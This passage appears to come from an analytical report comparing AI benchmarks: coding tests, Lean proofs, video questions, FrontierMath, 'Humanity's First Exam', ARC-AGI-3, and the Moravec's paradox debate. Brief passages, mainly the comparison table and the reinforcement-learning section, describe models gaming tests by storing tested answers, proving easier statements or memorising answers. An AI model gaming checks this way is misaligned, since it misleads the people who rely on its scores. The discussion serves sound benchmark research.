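Three invented test items illustrate the difference. The first is a coding item, which requires a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its author writes unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right result. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5.

The mathematics item is the statement that the sum of two odd numbers is even, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model writes a proof, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows the rules of logic.

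The video item shows someone repairing a bicycle puncture. The clip stops when the wheel is off and two levers are under the edge of the tyre. The model has to choose the next step: lift the tyre over the rim, pump up the new tube, put the wheel back or test the brakes.

| | Program with unit tests | Machine-checked proof | Next-action question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A written task | An exact statement | Sampled frames and a written goal |
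| Source of the correct answer | Running the program | Rules of logic, applied by the checker | What the person in the recording did next |
| Answers that get credit | Any program that passes | Any valid proof | One option |
| Work needed for a new item | Writing the task and the tests | Writing the statement exactly | Finding a clip and writing wrong options that are plausible |
| Human baseline | Programmers | Mathematicians, often from one branch | Almost any adult |
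| Typical shortcut | Storing the tested answers in the program | Proving an easier statement than the author intended | Choosing the usual next step without the video |

The program and the proof depend only on text, which the model receives exactly and in full. In the video item, the model first has to detect the levers. A wrong answer may mean that the model missed them or that it doesn't know how to change a tube.

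In a coding test on finding the median of a list, a program that sorts the list and one that searches for the middle value both pass. Similarly, the proof checker Lean accepts valid proofs that the test writer never thought of. The answer key for the video question accepts only one action, though a careful mechanic might check the tyre for glass before lifting it off. Fixing the level of detail in the options, as NVIDIA did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

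Shortcuts are also easier to expose in coding tests. A test writer can run a trusted program on a thousand random lists and use the results as new tests, and a program that relies on stored answers will fail them. With a recording of a physical task, researchers need a blind test, in which the model doesn't see the recording, or a second recording in which something else comes next, to find out whether the model chose "lift the tyre" only because that step usually follows the levers.

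Human baselines are easier to collect for video tests, because almost anyone can judge what a cook should do next, while few people could attempt a research problem in number theory. Even so, NVIDIA published no human scores with its questions.

### What 98% on FrontierMath means

Some mathematics tests require only an answer, without a proof. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI built with expert mathematicians. The model may reason at length and run code, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. It gets one point if the answer is right. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

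Models have improved very quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score as 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

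Part of the rise may come from a better answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected or removed 42% of them, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Even a perfect solver could have lost many points on the old version. A mathematics key can therefore be less accurate than a video key, but mathematicians can settle a dispute about it by checking the argument, while no calculation can settle whether the mechanic should have looked for glass first.

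OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version. That access can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen should remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 92% of the unseen ones.

As with multiple choice, a model can reach the correct final answer through incomplete reasoning, which limits what the score shows. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critique from the time of OpenAI's o3-mini, notes that FrontierMath uses only problems with easily graded answers, such as a whole number or a matrix. According to the critique, these problems usually require different skills from those needed for proofs. But a model is much less likely to guess a large whole number correctly than to guess the right option out of four.

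### What cheap marking does for training

A simple program can mark answers in mathematics and coding, which makes it easy to produce the verifiable rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Questions about the physical world usually have open-ended answers, and *Cosmos-Reason1* explains that this makes rewards hard to assign.

NVIDIA's researchers therefore turned physical questions into multiple choice. For the embodied questions, people had to remove ambiguous items and find options that were plausible but clearly wrong. They also spread the correct answers evenly across the options. If B were right 40% of the time, for example, the model could raise its reward by choosing B more often.

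The work of checking questions limited their supply. NVIDIA had only 1,092 checked questions for reinforcement learning, compared with more than 24,000 automatically generated questions and about 1.2 million embodied reasoning examples for fine-tuning, where the model imitates written answers.

NVIDIA drew from each set of questions with equal probability, and training ran for 500 rounds of 128 questions, or 64,000 draws. If the nine sets each got an equal share, training used each set about 7,100 times:

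| Question set | Questions | Average uses of each question |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, HoloAssist and driving | 200 each | 36 |
| BridgeData V2 | 240 | 30 |
| RoboVQA | 252 | 28 |
| Picture puzzle | 3,998 | 1.8 |
| Physical common sense | 5,133 | 1.4 |
| Playback direction | 9,994 | 0.7 |
| Vanishing object | 10,087 | 0.7 |

When the same question is used 36 times, a model can start to memorise which answer belongs to which clip. NVIDIA shuffled the options every time, which stops the model from memorising the right answer's letter but not its wording.

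Multiple choice also makes the reward noisier. If a model guesses among four options in each of its nine responses to a question, the chance that at least one response is right is

1 − 0.75⁹ = 92.5%

so training nearly always finds a lucky response to reinforce. If the answer is a whole number that a guess hits once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁹ = 0.9%. Over many questions most of this luck averages out, but any habit that works slightly more often than chance gets stronger.

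Lean's reward checks every step of a proof. Unit tests check a program's behaviour only on the tested inputs, and a multiple-choice reward checks only the chosen letter. NVIDIA's automatically generated questions made the multiple-choice reward easier to produce, but it still doesn't check the reasoning behind the answer.

A robot simulator can also compute rewards without human markers, but only for conditions that someone has programmed. BEHAVIOR counted burned bacon as cooked for this reason. Training on robot control would also be expensive. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning used 576,000 responses. An average GPT-6 Astra run on RoboDojo with the larger step limit cost $39, so that many robot runs would cost about $22 million at the same rate. A small model would be far cheaper to run, but each attempt would still take much longer than answering a multiple-choice question.

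### One exam with both kinds of task

Test makers choose how hard to make their tests, so a score of 98% on FrontierMath and 61 successes in 100 humanoid runs don't show that mathematics is easier for models than housework. For example, OpenAI reports lower scores for GPT-6 Astra on two coding tests, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE, although code is as easy to check as mathematics.

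A fairer comparison needs one exam with both kinds of task at a similar level. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, comes close. It has 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In others, it must edit a string of letters or follow an unusual formatting rule.

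The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, layouts or details. The variants show whether a model can do the task reliably or only in one version.

#### How the exam measures reliability

Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every prompt. If *c* of the six are right, the scores for that prompt are

pass@1 = *c* / 6

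pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers out of *m*. For example, C(6, 4) is 15, and C(*m*, 4) is zero if *m* is less than four. Pass@1 is the chance that one randomly picked answer is right, pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are right.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
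|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 values of the four prompts. It is the chance that all 16 answers, four for each prompt, are right. A single mistake among a model's 24 answers in a family lowers its score for that family from 100% to 33% (1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓).

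Even a small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a model is right 97% of the time and its attempts are independent, it gets four out of four right with probability 0.97⁴ = 88.5% and 16 out of 16 with probability 0.97¹⁶ = 61%. At that accuracy, a robot that has to read its surroundings correctly 16 times in a row would fail in about two runs out of five.

Real attempts are not independent, however. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 of 97.8%, which would give a pass^4 of 91.5% if attempts were independent, but its actual pass^4 was 97.5%. Roughly nine tenths of its errors came from about 11 prompts that it got wrong almost every time, so asking it again rarely helps. A robot using this model would therefore benefit more from a second camera angle than from running the model again on the same image.

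Weaker models are less predictable. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts a model always got wrong, and the rest came from prompts it got right only some of the time.

#### Pictures cause most of the errors

The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or direction in the picture or miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second model's assignments gave a share of 72%.

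Prompts with pictures make up 58% of the exam, which explains part of the 73%. Even allowing for that, wrong answers were about twice as common on prompts with pictures as on those without. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failures.

This table gives family pass^4 for five of the models:

| | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
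|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 40 | 18 | 27 | 51 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 51.5 |

More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's highest reasoning setting with its low one and averaged the gains in family pass^4:

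| Skill | Families | Gain from more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Following constraints | 13 | 28.5 points |
| Editing sequences | 6 | 26.0 points |
| Common sense and physical reasoning | 4 | 13.8 points |
| Spatial reasoning | 17 | 13.1 points |
| Reading text in pictures | 11 | 5.7 points |
| Interpreting arrows and pointers | 11 | 2.0 points |
| Counting objects | 12 | 1.9 points |

The 18 models averaged only about 50% on the vision families at the low setting, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the small gains. A better explanation is the one Zhou and colleagues suggested for the Qwen models, that reasoning in text can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture. Spatial and physical questions fall in between, perhaps because they require both seeing the objects and working out what follows from their positions.

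#### What the exam leaves out

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks in general. Most of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, which makes comparisons among them fairer, but the choice of prompts can still affect the balance between pictures and text.

The exam also has only four families, or 16 prompts, that test common sense and physical reasoning, and none of the prompts uses video. A model could therefore do well on the whole exam without being able to tell whether a ball should have bounced.

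The exam's human baseline is lower than the word "elementary" suggests. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original prompts right, while GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 on all the prompts was 97.8%. People did not attempt the variants or repeat any prompts. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time if every attempt were independent. People's errors wouldn't be independent either, but a model with a family pass^4 of 92.4% may well be more reliable than a person on this exam.

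### Games that a model can write down

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning by interaction, which question sets leave out. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to find out by trial what its actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%.

The model did this by turning each game into symbols. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording, for instance, that the player was at position (24, 20), carried nothing and faced west. It wrote plans as lists of operations, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and retracting another to length 2. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote search programs for a maze-like game and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

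ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to their skill at puzzles. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the model's result isn't inflated by counting those who gave up.

The score depended heavily on the model's memory. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Another set-up also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With these changes, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting and reached 99.9%.

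These results are strong evidence that current models can learn by acting in a world with exact positions, fixed rules and actions that always have the same effect. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In a kitchen, the model has to estimate positions from camera images, and a plan based on a wrong estimate fails however good the reasoning is, as happened with the mug.

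### Is it Moravec's paradox?

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation is that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People perceive and move so easily that they don't notice how complex these skills are, while reasoning feels hard because people are still bad at it. Engineers should therefore find perception and movement harder to reproduce than reasoning. This would explain why a model can solve research problems in mathematics but struggles to load a dishwasher.

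The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers give little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and a pattern based only on those tasks will look like a paradox.

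*Humanity's First Exam* compares people's accuracy with models', though not on the fair sample that Narayanan asks for. Across 19 types of task, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the two. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, while models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. But the designers had looked for prompts that seemed easy for people and that some model had failed, so the correlation describes only a small part of the range of possible tasks.

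#### The case for feedback

Narayanan suggests that the real limits on AI may include a lack of verifiers, which give fast, accurate feedback on millions of attempts. A chess program gets this feedback from the rules, but nothing similar exists for legal arguments.

Moravec's explanation, based on evolutionary age, predicts that legal reasoning should be easy for machines and perception should stay hard. The feedback explanation predicts that legal reasoning should be hard, and that a perceptual task should become easier once a program can mark it. The results on playback direction support the feedback explanation. People have always perceived the direction of events, yet a model outscored them after training on automatically marked clips. The model also needed a change in how it processed frames, so lack of feedback wasn't the only obstacle.

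*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) takes a similar view of core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that children acquire early. The paper argues that the design of current language models does not rule out core knowledge, and proposes supplying it through large amounts of synthetic training data. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, a 2025 conference presentation, also connects multimodal models' failures at simple tasks with Moravec's paradox.

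#### The case for perception

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on BabyVision, a test on which older models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored far below people. BabyVision's creators attribute the gap to a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the models turn a picture into something like a description before they reason about it and lose whatever is hard to describe.

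*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Herrington and Swift, 2026) tested whether models can use the blur along the edge where one object covers another, which people use effortlessly to judge which object is nearer. The models seemed to apply a verbal rule that a sharp edge means a closer object, even when the picture contradicted it. A robot relying on this shortcut could misjudge which object it would hit first.

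If a model loses visual information before it starts reasoning, more reasoning won't recover it. This is consistent with the small gains on the vision prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. Better encoders and more visual training data might preserve that information. Perception and feedback are therefore compatible explanations, and neither implies that the gap is permanent.

Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. That breakthrough didn't solve vision as a whole, and models in 2026 still miscount overlapping objects, but they are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision families, 16 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. Vision is no longer GPT-6.2 Astra's weakest category, although its lead over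 reasoning and language is too small to mean much.

The gap is easiest to close on still pictures, because developers have a huge supply of them and can often check the answers. There is less evidence about physical action. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the toy piano, but the models hardly ever got a dish into the rack. A simulator can check whether a dish is in the rack as easily as whether a piano key is down, so a lack of automatic marking can't fully explain the difference.
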